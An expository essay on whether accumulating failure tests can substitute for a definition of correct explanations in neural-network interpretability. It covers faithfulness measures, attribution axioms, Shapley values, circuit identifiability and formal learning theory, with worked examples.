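# Can accumulating failure tests substitute for a definition of a correct explanation?

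## Judging explanations without a standard of correctness

A neural network turns an input into an output using a very large number of numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. A person cannot tell from reading the weights why the network labelled one scan cancerous and another healthy. Researchers in explainable AI, also known as interpretability, try to explain such outputs. An explanation method is a procedure that takes a trained network, and often a particular input, and returns an account of how the network produces its output.

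Researchers have built many explanation methods without agreeing on what makes an explanation correct. In place of a definition, they often use failure tests. A failure test checks a condition that its designers consider necessary for correctness, so failing it counts against a method, but passing it does not prove the method correct. A suite is a collection of such tests applied together. Whether a growing suite can substitute for the missing definition depends first on what explanation methods produce and what it would mean for their output to be correct.

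### Four kinds of explanation method

Suppose a network reads film reviews and labels each one positive or negative. One way to explain a label is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its importance to the output. The word "superb" might get a high score and "the" a score near zero. For an image, the scores form a picture called a saliency map or heat map.

Other methods examine the network's activations, the intermediate values it computes between input and output. A probe is a small model trained to read a property from the activations, such as whether the reviewer is being sarcastic. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model trained to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction has one meaning. For example, one direction might be active on passages about acting and another on praise. A circuit is a subset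 of the network's components said to carry out a given behaviour, such as reversing the effect of "good" when it follows "not".

These methods can go wrong in different ways. An attribution is wrong if the output did not depend on the highlighted word. A probe can succeed on information that the network holds but never uses. The directions in an SAE's dictionary may reflect how researchers trained it more than how the network works. A circuit may leave out components that matter. A single definition of correctness would have to cover all these cases.

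### Faithfulness and the missing comparison

Most researchers want explanations to be faithful, meaning that they match what the network actually computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. An explanation can easily have one without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce convincing reasons for another model's predictions, but those reasons may have played no part in the predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasons the model never used, which may be the worst outcome.

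Measuring faithfulness directly would require comparing the explanation with the network's true reasoning, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal. If people already understood the model, they would not need an explanation, so, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, they can neither judge faithfulness by inspection nor supply correct answers to train or grade a method on. A researcher who has the weights can compute every intermediate value exactly, but there is no agreed rule for deciding which short account of those values is right. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. It adds that the network is faithful to its own behaviour, but that offering it as its own explanation defeats the purpose.

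Human expectations are a poor substitute for a standard of correctness. One early evaluation of heat maps for image classifiers counted a map as successful if a box around its brightest region sufficiently overlapped the box marking the object. Mucsányi and colleagues object that this comparison uses the image and its label but not the network. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a correct map will highlight the snow and fail the test. Someone who only inspects a strange-looking map cannot tell whether the explanation is wrong or whether it accurately describes a flawed model.

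Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) wrote in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, still describe faithfulness as a requirement that is common to the field but incompletely specified. Two of the measures they analyse illustrate the gap. Sufficiency measures whether the highlighted words alone sustain the prediction, and comprehensiveness measures whether the prediction collapses without them. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", either of which would be enough for a positive label, and an explanation highlights only "superb". The explanation does well on sufficiency because keeping that word alone preserves the label, but badly on comprehensiveness because deleting it leaves "wonderful",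 which also preserves the label. Whether the explanation is faithful depends on whether "superb" was presented as sufficient for the label or necessary for it, and the general idea of faithfulness leaves that open.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A necessary condition is one that every correct explanation meets. A sufficient condition is one that guarantees correctness, so it would serve as a success criterion. Failure tests check only necessary conditions, and the example of a very small model shows how much these tests leave undecided.

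The function f(x) = 3x₁ + 0x₂ has an output of 6 for the input x = (2, 5). One candidate attribution is the gradient, (3, 0), which is the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. A second is the gradient times the input, (6, 0). A third is the input itself, (2, 5), as if larger inputs were always more important. The first failure test requires a score of zero for any input that the function does not use. The second requires the scores to change when the weights change, in this case when the weight on x₁ goes from 3 to 4.

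| Candidate | Scores | Zero for the unused input? | Scores after the weight change | Scores change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 0) | Yes | (4, 0) | Yes |
| Gradient times input | (6, 0) | Yes | (8, 0) | Yes |
| Input itself | (2, 5) | No | (2, 5) | No |

The input itself fails both tests. This result is useful because a heat map that largely reproduces the input image can look persuasive. The randomization test that Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018 applies the same idea to full-sized image classifiers. The other two candidates pass both tests but disagree with each other.

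The gradient and gradient times input disagree because they measure different things. The gradient measures the effect of a small change. If x₁ rises by one, the output rises by three. Gradient times input measures contribution relative to an input of zero, and by that measure x₁ accounts for all 6 units of the output. The two can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. With $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second, the gradient is (1.05, 10), which ranks the second higher. Gradient times input is (105,000, 10,000), which ranks the first higher. The gradient is useful for deciding where to put the next dollar, and the product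 for explaining where the $115,000 came from. Yeh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, therefore advise comparing the two kinds of attribution separately.

A further test could break the tie. If the scores had to add up to the output, the gradient would fail in the small model, because its scores add up to 3 and the output is 6. Requiring this sum would assume that contribution is the question of interest, so the test would introduce part of a definition without exposing any error in the gradient. The cube of each weight, (27, 0), also passes both of the original tests, although it answers no question that anyone is likely to ask.

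The tests also look better on the small model than they would on real networks, because both conditions are hard to dispute there. For real networks, the claim that a condition is necessary is often an assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg find that a family of published tests rests on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models whose predictions agree. But two networks could reach the same answers in different ways, and a correct method should then explain them differently. The test would produce a false rejection, in which a correct explanation fails a condition that was never necessary.

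A second difficulty with strict failure tests is that they may reject every explanation method. Explanations simplify and so lose information, from which Jacovi and Goldberg infer that any method's explanations will diverge from the model's reasoning on some inputs. One such input is enough to show that a method is unfaithful, but showing that it is faithful would require checking a very large number of inputs, perhaps all of them. They therefore expect tests that label methods either "faithful" or "unfaithful" to keep returning "unfaithful". They call instead for a graded notion, under which a method could be faithful enough for one task, such as film reviews, but not for another, or only for some region of inputs. This requires a scale, whose exact form they leave as a challenge to the field.

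### Three jobs for a suite

How much this matters depends on what people want the suite to do. The most modest use is rejecting bad methods. Two tests were enough to reject the input itself as an explanation. People can accept that result without a definition of a correct explanation, as long as they agree that the conditions are necessary and that the tests measured them properly.

Ranking methods requires more than failure tests. Gradient and gradient times input have identical records on the two tests, and when two methods fail different tests, someone has to decide which failure is worse. Graded scores do not remove the problem. Shanklin and colleagues show that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the other two measures. Infidelity compares the changes in output that an attribution predicts with those that occur.

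Certifying a method as correct is harder than rejecting or ranking methods, because it requires either a success criterion or an argument that no incorrect explanation could pass the whole test suite. The following sections cover rejecting, ranking and certifying separately, since a suite that works well for one may be useless for another.

### How common the practice is

The position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports two surveys that bear on how far testing has outpaced definition. For the first, a language model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR. It classed 77% of the papers as proposing a new method, 56% as claiming to run experiments on faithfulness, and only 11% as containing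 any formal definition of what explainability or interpretability entails. Taken at face value, these figures mean that at least 45% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness without formally defining the goal.

The exact numbers deserve some caution. The language model recorded what papers claim without assessing whether the claims hold up. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. The error rate of around 12% is as large as the share of papers said to contain a definition, so it is safer to conclude that few papers contain one than that 11% do. The main survey also covers only three venues, although formal definitions were even rarer in a smaller check of one computer-vision and one language-processing conference.

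Their second survey asked people who use explanation methods about a recent project. Of 34 researchers and practitioners, 38.2% said they had relied on sanity checks to judge whether explanations were correct, and 44.1% had compared explanations with expert knowledge, which on Jacovi and Goldberg's account measures plausibility. Nearly a quarter had not evaluated correctness at all. One of the two most common difficulties, named by 44.1%, was not knowing how to check explanation quality.

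The sample of 34 is small, and 70.6% of it worked in academia. It excludes the nine of the survey's 43 respondents who had used only models simple enough to read directly. Respondents could tick several answers, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to reply. The option that 38.2% chose, "sanity checks relevant to the problem domain", could mean a formal failure test or a quick look for absurd results. The survey is therefore better evidence that people lack a standard than that they have replaced it with a systematic suite of failure tests.

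Even an imperfect failure test improves on the anecdotal evidence that such tests were apparently meant to replace. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, and found that one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, had already blamed such reliance on intuition for illusory progress, and urged researchers to state hypotheses that an experiment could refute.

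### The positions in dispute

One position is that failure tests are enough to weed out bad methods. Mucsányi and colleagues come close to this view when they treat such a test as a bare minimum and a method that fails it as unusable. A second position is that a definition must come first, as Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) demand in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A third is that usefulness should replace both the tests and the definition, so that researchers judge an explanation by what it enables people to do.

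Few people hold the third position in its pure form. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want methods judged on usefulness as well as on how well they explain. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind goes further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, because it was disappointed with its own measurements. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and tracked progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations from a small number of directions. The error fell, but the researchers could not say what a lower, still imperfect error meant. They learned more from a concrete task. They had predicted that a classifier built on an SAE's directions would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and it mostly did not.

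Jacovi and Goldberg had already described how usefulness can mislead. A system might highlight random content words whenever the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users will trust the sensible-looking explanations, discount the others, and make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents the model's reasoning. The objection applies most directly to studies that score human users. It applies less to a task like DeepMind's classifier, where the result doesn't depend on users' impressions, but success there would still have shown only that the SAE's directions were good for classifying, not that each direction's label was accurate.

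## Whether a growing suite of tests must converge

One hope for certifying a method with failure tests alone is that the surviving set, meaning the explanations that have passed every test so far, will converge. Every new test would remove some incorrect explanations, so a long enough suite should leave only the correct one.

"Converge" can mean that the set of surviving explanations stops shrinking, shrinks to one, or shrinks to the correct one. If the list of candidates is finite, the set must eventually stop shrinking, but thousands could remain. It shrinks to one only if every other candidate fails some test. The last survivor is correct only if the correct explanation was on the list and no test wrongly rejected it. For the small model f(x) = 3x₁ + 0x₂, someone who had considered only the input itself and the cube of each weight as candidates would have been left with the cube.

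Agreement between methods has the same weakness. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes whether methods such as SAEs and probes arrive at equivalent features from whether any of them recovers the true ones, and suggests that agreement is easier to study.

### Queries, candidates and errors

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a framework in which these questions have precise answers. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics found responses to emotional scenes in a dead fish. The framework has three ingredients:

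- A distribution of queries, μ. A query is a question about the network that has a definite answer, such as what it would output on a given input if one activation were set to zero. The distribution records which queries matter and how much.
- A class of admissible explanations, such as all circuits or all linear probes.
- A measure of error, D, which compares the explanation's answer to a query with the network's own answer.

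The score of an explanation e is its average error over the queries:

L(e) = average, over queries q drawn from μ, of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The best explanation is the one with the lowest L. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation achieves this minimum, ignoring differences agreed not to matter. Familiar measures fit this scheme. Probe accuracy is a score on queries that don't interfere with the network. Other measures use interchange interventions, which replace an internal value with the value it takes on another input, to test whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. A failure test is also a query, one that every correct explanation must answer without error.

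If some admissible explanation answers every query exactly, the surviving set consists of the explanations with no errors. Adding queries can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged, because any explanation that answers every query in the larger suite correctly also answers every query in the smaller one correctly. Dropping queries therefore cannot make a task identifiable.

The result depends heavily on its first assumption. If every explanation diverges from the model somewhere, as Jacovi and Goldberg expect, a sufficiently thorough suite of exact tests rejects them all, and researchers have to keep the best-scoring explanations instead. The best-scoring explanation can keep changing as queries accumulate. For example, one explanation might have errors of 0.1 and 0.5 on two queries, while its rival has errors of 0.2 and 0.1. The rival scores worse on the first query but better over both,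 with an average error of 0.15 compared with 0.30. A third query could reverse the order again.

How the queries are weighted also matters. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out that tests that randomly swap internal values with probability 0.1 certify a different claim from tests that do so with probability 0.5. At 0.5, the explanation must hold up under much more severe interference.

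### A network with two pathways

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a tiny network to show what extra tests can and cannot do. The input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Y therefore always equals X, and either component alone would be enough to produce it.

The four candidate circuits are the empty one, {A}, {B} and {A, B}. A circuit's prediction for a query is the network's output when every component outside the circuit stays at 0, even if the query intervenes on one of those components. The table gives the network's output and each circuit's prediction.

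| Query | Network | Empty | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | X | 0 | X | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | 0 | X | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | X | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | 0 | X | 0 | X |

Tests of the output alone reject only the empty circuit, which gives the wrong output whenever X is 1. The network has two possible inputs, so these tests are exhaustive, but three circuits still pass them.

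Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B}, the only circuit that passes the remaining tests, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no preference that treats the two components alike can break the tie.

Interventions on single components do settle which explanation is correct. When A is set to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever the input, but {B} still predicts X, which is wrong if X is 0. When A is set to 0, the network still outputs X through B, but {A} predicts 0, which is wrong if X is 1. Only {A, B} gets all five rows right. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 is an interchange intervention, because A takes the value 1 when the input is 1.

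The designer of this network knew in advance which tests to add, but researchers studying a real network do not. A researcher who had seen only the output tests would have had no sign that anything was missing, because {A} passed them all. In a large network, a redundant pathway may be active only on some inputs, and finding interventions that separate the candidates is an open problem. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists the assumptions that studies of this kind rely on, including the one {A} violates, that the chosen components account for every causal pathway. Per Martin-Löf proved that a single universal test for random sequences can replace all the computable ones, but explanation research has no comparable result.

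Tests also work only on candidates that somebody has proposed. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a network with three components. The first two both compute ReLU(x), which equals x for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, and the third outputs x unchanged. The network outputs the first minus the second plus the third, which equals x because the first two cancel. The third component alone is a faithful circuit, but a search that removes one component at a time never reaches it. For a positive x, removing the first component changes the output to 0, removing the second changes it to 2x, and removing the third changes it to 0. The search therefore rejects every removal and keeps the whole network.

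### Counting the survivors

There are usually far more candidate explanations than anyone can check, so it is hard to measure how many survive in practice. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, avoided this problem by using very small networks. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then searched for explanations in two ways.

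In one search, the team first enumerated all the circuits, ran each as a standalone network and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they then looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

The other search began with an algorithm. XOR can be written as many combinations of AND, OR and NOT, and the team picked two. For each, they looked for groups of neurons whose values could stand for the intermediate steps, and tested every match with interchange interventions. They found 159 matches with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

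The 159 explanations are stronger evidence than the 45,543 because they had passed interchange interventions and still differed on which algorithm the network was running. The 45,543 had to reproduce the output and fit the activations, but did not have to pass interchange interventions, which might have removed many of them, as they did in the two-pathway network.

These counts also depend on what makes two explanations different. Méloux and colleagues ignored trivial relabellings, such as swapping 0 and 1, but treated the same algorithm in a different group of neurons as a rival explanation. A researcher who cared only about the algorithm would count far fewer rivals, though still more than one.

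The problem was worse in larger networks. The team repeated the searches on networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer, trained to compute various logic gates. From the smallest size to the largest, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the team skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the team found no further significant change beyond four gates.

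Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can look for counterexamples. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, using a standard task and GPT-2, an early language model. Given a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a bag to", the model should prefer "Anna" to "Tom". They found one circuit for the task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

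Two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both performed the task with 100% accuracy. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of those used by either, which is close to what chance would produce. When either circuit was removed, the rest of the network chose the right name only about 46% of the time, roughly as often as guessing would. Two almost separate explanations therefore passed tests of both whether the circuit was enough to do the task and whether the network could do it without the circuit.

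Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-2 has many mechanisms for one task. But their accuracy test switches off more than 96% of the network's connections, so its results are better evidence of what each circuit can do alone than of what the intact model does.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) draw nearly the opposite conclusion from similar results. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models on a task that required copying a token (a word or part of one) from earlier in the text. They varied only whether the tokens were common or rare. The circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, but connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In the four larger models, a core that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with the same group returned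 different circuits. They conclude that the search was sampling from a class of interchangeable circuits that carry out one computation.

Their tests might have been too weak to detect real differences, so they ran a control. They trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed in six of them that the rules used different components. The tests detected the difference in those six, but could still miss differences inside a component, because the method treats each component as a single unit.

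### What a run of passes is worth

Even if many incorrect explanations could survive, passing a long series of tests should raise confidence. How much depends on the tests. Suppose that 10% of candidate methods are correct, that a correct method always passes, and that an incorrect one passes each test 80% of the time. If the tests are independent, the probability that a method is correct after n passes is

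0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ)

Ten passes raise the probability that the method is correct from 10% to about 51%, and it takes 24 passes to get above 95%. If the tests are instead fully dependent, so that any method that passes one passes them all, the ten tests count as one. The probability then rises only to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), or about 12%.

Real suites fall in between. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, for instance, both delete words from the input, so a method that benefits from the network's odd behaviour on broken sentences could do well on both. One stricter test can provide more evidence than many weaker ones. If incorrect methods passed a test only 10% of the time, a single pass would raise the probability that a method is correct to about 53%, slightly more than the ten independent tests did.

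The calculation so far has assumed that a correct method never fails. Suppose instead that each test falsely rejects a correct explanation 5% of the time. A correct explanation then survives twenty independent tests with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. This probability approaches zero as the suite grows, so the surviving set can converge to the empty set.

A suite can tolerate a few failures, but choosing how many to allow requires knowing both error rates. If it allows two failures in twenty tests, a correct explanation passes about 92% of the time and an incorrect one about 21%.

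Estimating the 80%, the rate at which incorrect explanations pass, requires explanations known to be incorrect, and estimating the 5% requires explanations known to be correct. Networks with random weights can supply incorrect ones, as in the probing experiments on BERT and Pythia in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, although a test that catches explanations of random networks may miss subtler mistakes. Researchers can also build a mechanism into a network so that they know the right answer. Either way, they need a standard of correctness for at least those cases before they can work out how far to trust the suite's results elsewhere.

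### Converging without knowing it

An inquiry can also reach the correct answer without anyone being able to tell that it has. Formal learning theory, which studies when an inquiry is guaranteed to arrive at the truth, grew partly out of Mark Gold's 1967 work on language learning. In Gold's model, a learner receives sentences from an unknown language one at a time and guesses a grammar after each one. The learner identifies the language in the limit if, after finitely many wrong guesses, it stays with a correct grammar. As the encyclopedia article *Language identification in the limit* notes, the learner need not be able to announce its success, since a counterexample to any guess might arrive arbitrarily late.

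The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) illustrates this with ravens. Someone who believes that all ravens are black until a raven of another colour turns up will eventually settle on the right answer. If the belief is false, some observation will eventually show that, but if it is true, no number of black ravens will prove it. The claim is therefore refutable but not verifiable. The claim that an explanation would pass every test in an endless series has the same form.

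A researcher's best guess can converge even while infinitely many hypotheses survive the tests. Suppose one hypothesis is that a network uses the same procedure on texts of every length, and the rivals are that it switches to another procedure after one word, after two words, and so on. A researcher tests each length in turn. After a hundred passes, infinitely many rivals remain, since the switch could come at any greater length. But a researcher who assumes there is no switch until a test reveals one will change their mind at most once and end up with the right answer.

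Kevin Kelly proved in 1996 exactly when such a guarantee is possible. Given a finite or countable list of mutually exclusive hypotheses that covers every possibility, a reliable method exists if and only if each hypothesis is equivalent to a finite or countable set of refutable alternatives joined by "or". Accumulating failure tests can therefore be enough in the long run, provided that the list is complete and the right refutations are available.

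Tests that can decide between rival explanations are not always available. Clark Glymour argued in 1994 that some theories about the organisation of the mind predict the same responses to every stimulus, so no amount of evidence about responses can decide between them. Jeffrey Bub showed in the same year that such evidence would be enough under certain restrictive assumptions about how the parts of a mind connect. Similarly, output tests could not separate the circuits of the two-pathway network, but a different kind of evidence could.

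Individual failures cannot refute a claim that allows exceptions, as claims about explanations usually do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the hypotheses that all but finitely many swans are white and that all but finitely many are black. No finite set of sightings refutes either one, because the swans that don't fit could all be exceptions. Someone who kept the first hypothesis until the evidence contradicted it could keep it forever, even if every later swan was black. A reliable method instead switches hypotheses when a clear majority of swans has the other colour. Similarly, a researcher who claims that an explanation is faithful apart from some exceptions has to keep track of how often it fails.

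Critics of formal learning theory have long objected that convergence in the limit is compatible with any behaviour in the short run. One response is to also require that inquirers change their minds as few times as possible. This requirement favours the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. When several are equally simple, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises withholding judgement or asserting only that one of them is true.

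### When several survivors are the answer

Pluralists go further and argue that a set of surviving explanations may be the right final answer. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent from physics. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world with different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and few physicists feel a need to eliminate either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise recommends that when a task is not identifiable, researchers report the whole set of equally good explanations rather than pick one arbitrarily. For the two-pathway network, someone with only output tests should report that either pathway suffices.

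The same paper argues that identifiability matters at least as much to realists, who believe that a network runs one particular algorithm and want to know which. They too need evidence that singles the algorithm out.

Whether it is safe to stop at a set of surviving explanations depends on how people will use it. Suppose an engineer wants to change the two-pathway network's output and picks {A} from the set because it passed every output test. Switching off A won't change the output, because B still copies the input. The three surviving circuits account for the output equally well, but they imply different ways to change it. It is reasonable to stop at a set if all the explanations in it predict the same result for every intervention that anyone has reason to make.

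Pluralism also requires the survivors to be acceptable explanations, and passing the tests so far does not guarantee that. To exclude the cube of each weight, for example, researchers must decide which questions an attribution should answer. The definition of identifiability requires a similar judgement because it ignores differences that researchers agree do not matter, and they have to reach that agreement by some means other than failure tests.

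## Axioms and definitions that have been proposed

When several explanations pass every test, researchers can try to state more fully what they want from a correct one. For feature attribution, they have mostly done this with axioms, which are conditions that a method must satisfy for every network and every input. An axiom expresses a necessary condition, as a failure test does, but a test covers only the cases that someone ran, while researchers can prove that a method never violates an axiom. A list of axioms may even rule out every method but one.

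### Axioms for feature attribution

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, turned to axioms because they could not think of an experiment that separated bad attributions from other causes of strange results. A common experiment altered the highest-scoring pixels of an image and measured how far the network's output fell. But the altered images are unlike anything in the training data, so a strange result could come from the altered image, a fault in the network or a bad attribution.

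Their approach scores each feature relative to a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. They rely on six axioms:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- Dummy: a feature that the function does not depend on gets a score of zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores.
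- Completeness: the scores add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: two features that are interchangeable in the function, and equal in both the input and the baseline, get equal scores.

The gradient fails the first of these. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output has changed by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore proposed integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

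score of feature i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1.

Implementation invariance requires an attribution to ignore how the network arrives at its output. This makes sense for Sundararajan and colleagues, who wanted to understand the network's input-output behaviour. It would be a mistake for someone looking for circuits, because the two-pathway network computes the same function as a network with a single pathway, so the axiom would require the same attributions for both.

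More than one method satisfies all six axioms. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, also does, and it can disagree with integrated gradients. One example is the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives (1, 0), because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives (½, ½). Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective".

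### What Shapley values leave open

Lloyd Shapley's rule divides a payoff among the players who earned it together. Let v(S) be the payoff that a group of players S can obtain by itself. As *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) sets out for model explanation, exactly one division satisfies four axioms: linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency, which is completeness under another name. Each player receives the average of what they add to the group, taken over every order in which the n players could join:

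φᵢ = Σ over groups S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here a list of necessary conditions rules out every candidate but one, as a growing test suite was supposed to do. How much the remaining candidate reveals is a separate question. Suppose two models each take two yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂. One outputs x₁ AND x₂, and the other outputs x₁ OR x₂. Both output 1 for the input (1, 1) and 0 for a baseline of (0, 0). With an absent feature set to 0, the contributions are as follows.

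| Order of joining | AND: x₁ adds | AND: x₂ adds | OR: x₁ adds | OR: x₂ adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The AND and OR models both get (½, ½). If they decided on loans, an applicant with both features would lose the loan under AND if either feature changed, but would keep it under OR if only one changed. No formula that satisfies completeness and symmetry can show this difference, because completeness requires the scores to add up to 1 and symmetry requires interchangeable features to get equal scores. The models can be told apart before averaging, since v({x₁}) is 0 for AND and 1 for OR.

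The formula also needs a value function, v. A game comes with one, but for a neural network someone has to decide what the model outputs when only some features are known. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compare several ways to do this and find that they give such different scores that the uniqueness result loses its meaning. One replaces each missing feature with its baseline value. Another, the conditional approach, averages the model's output over the data points that match the known features.

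They illustrate the difference with a model f(x, y) = y², which ignores x. Nearly all the data points are (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, and a very rare one is (5, 5). The average output is about 2.5, and the output at (5, 5) is 25. Learning either that x = 5 or that y = 5 identifies the rare point, so it raises the expected output from about 2.5 to 25. The conditional approach therefore divides the increase of 22.5 equally between x and y, giving x a score of 11.25. The baseline approach gives x a score of zero.

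The same thing happened with a linear model that Sundararajan and Najmi trained to predict the progression of diabetes. The model used only three of its ten features, but the conditional approach gave each of the other seven a non-zero score. An auditor checking whether a model uses a protected characteristic would wrongly conclude from such a score that it does.

Strictly speaking, these results violate no axiom. The dummy axiom holds for the value function, in which x is informative, even though it fails for the model. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) makes this explicit by restating the axiom so that a feature must get zero only if it affects neither the model nor the data distribution. Researchers still have to choose a value function, and the choice depends on whether they want to know which features the model uses or what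 a feature's value reveals about the output. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and sets the alternative aside.

### What complete and linear attributions cannot show

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that if an attribution method is complete and linear, its scores are not in general a safe guide to what would happen if a feature changed, though people often read them that way. For example, we can't safely infer that a higher income would help a loan application because income has a positive score, or that income makes no difference because its score is zero. The result applies to integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values.

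A model with one feature shows why. Let f(x) = x, and let g(x) = 4x up to x = ½ and 3 − 2x beyond it. Both functions are 0 at the baseline of 0 and 1 at the input of 1, so completeness requires the feature's score to be 1 for both. But raising x slightly above 1 increases f and decreases g. The gradient at the input is 1 for f and −2 for g, so its sign gives the right direction for each.

The theorem generalises this. Suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours a model shows near an input, such as rising or falling with a feature, and decides by a rule that uses only the attribution. The rule has a worst-case probability of being right for models with the first behaviour, and another for models with the second. These two probabilities add up to at most 1, a total the user could also reach by tossing a coin (0.5 + 0.5) or always giving the same answer (1 + 0).

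The result assumes that the feature can vary around the input and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as ordinary neural networks can. The theorem does not apply to linear models, or to gradients when the question is about a sufficiently small change. A user who knows more about the model or how it was trained could also do better.

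Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained networks are easier to interpret than the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, then used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods such as gradients did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image experiments tested single pixels, whereas people who look at heat maps usually care about regions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also gives an impossibility result for scores for individual features, which holds even for very simple functions with correlated features, and a positive result for scores for groups of features.

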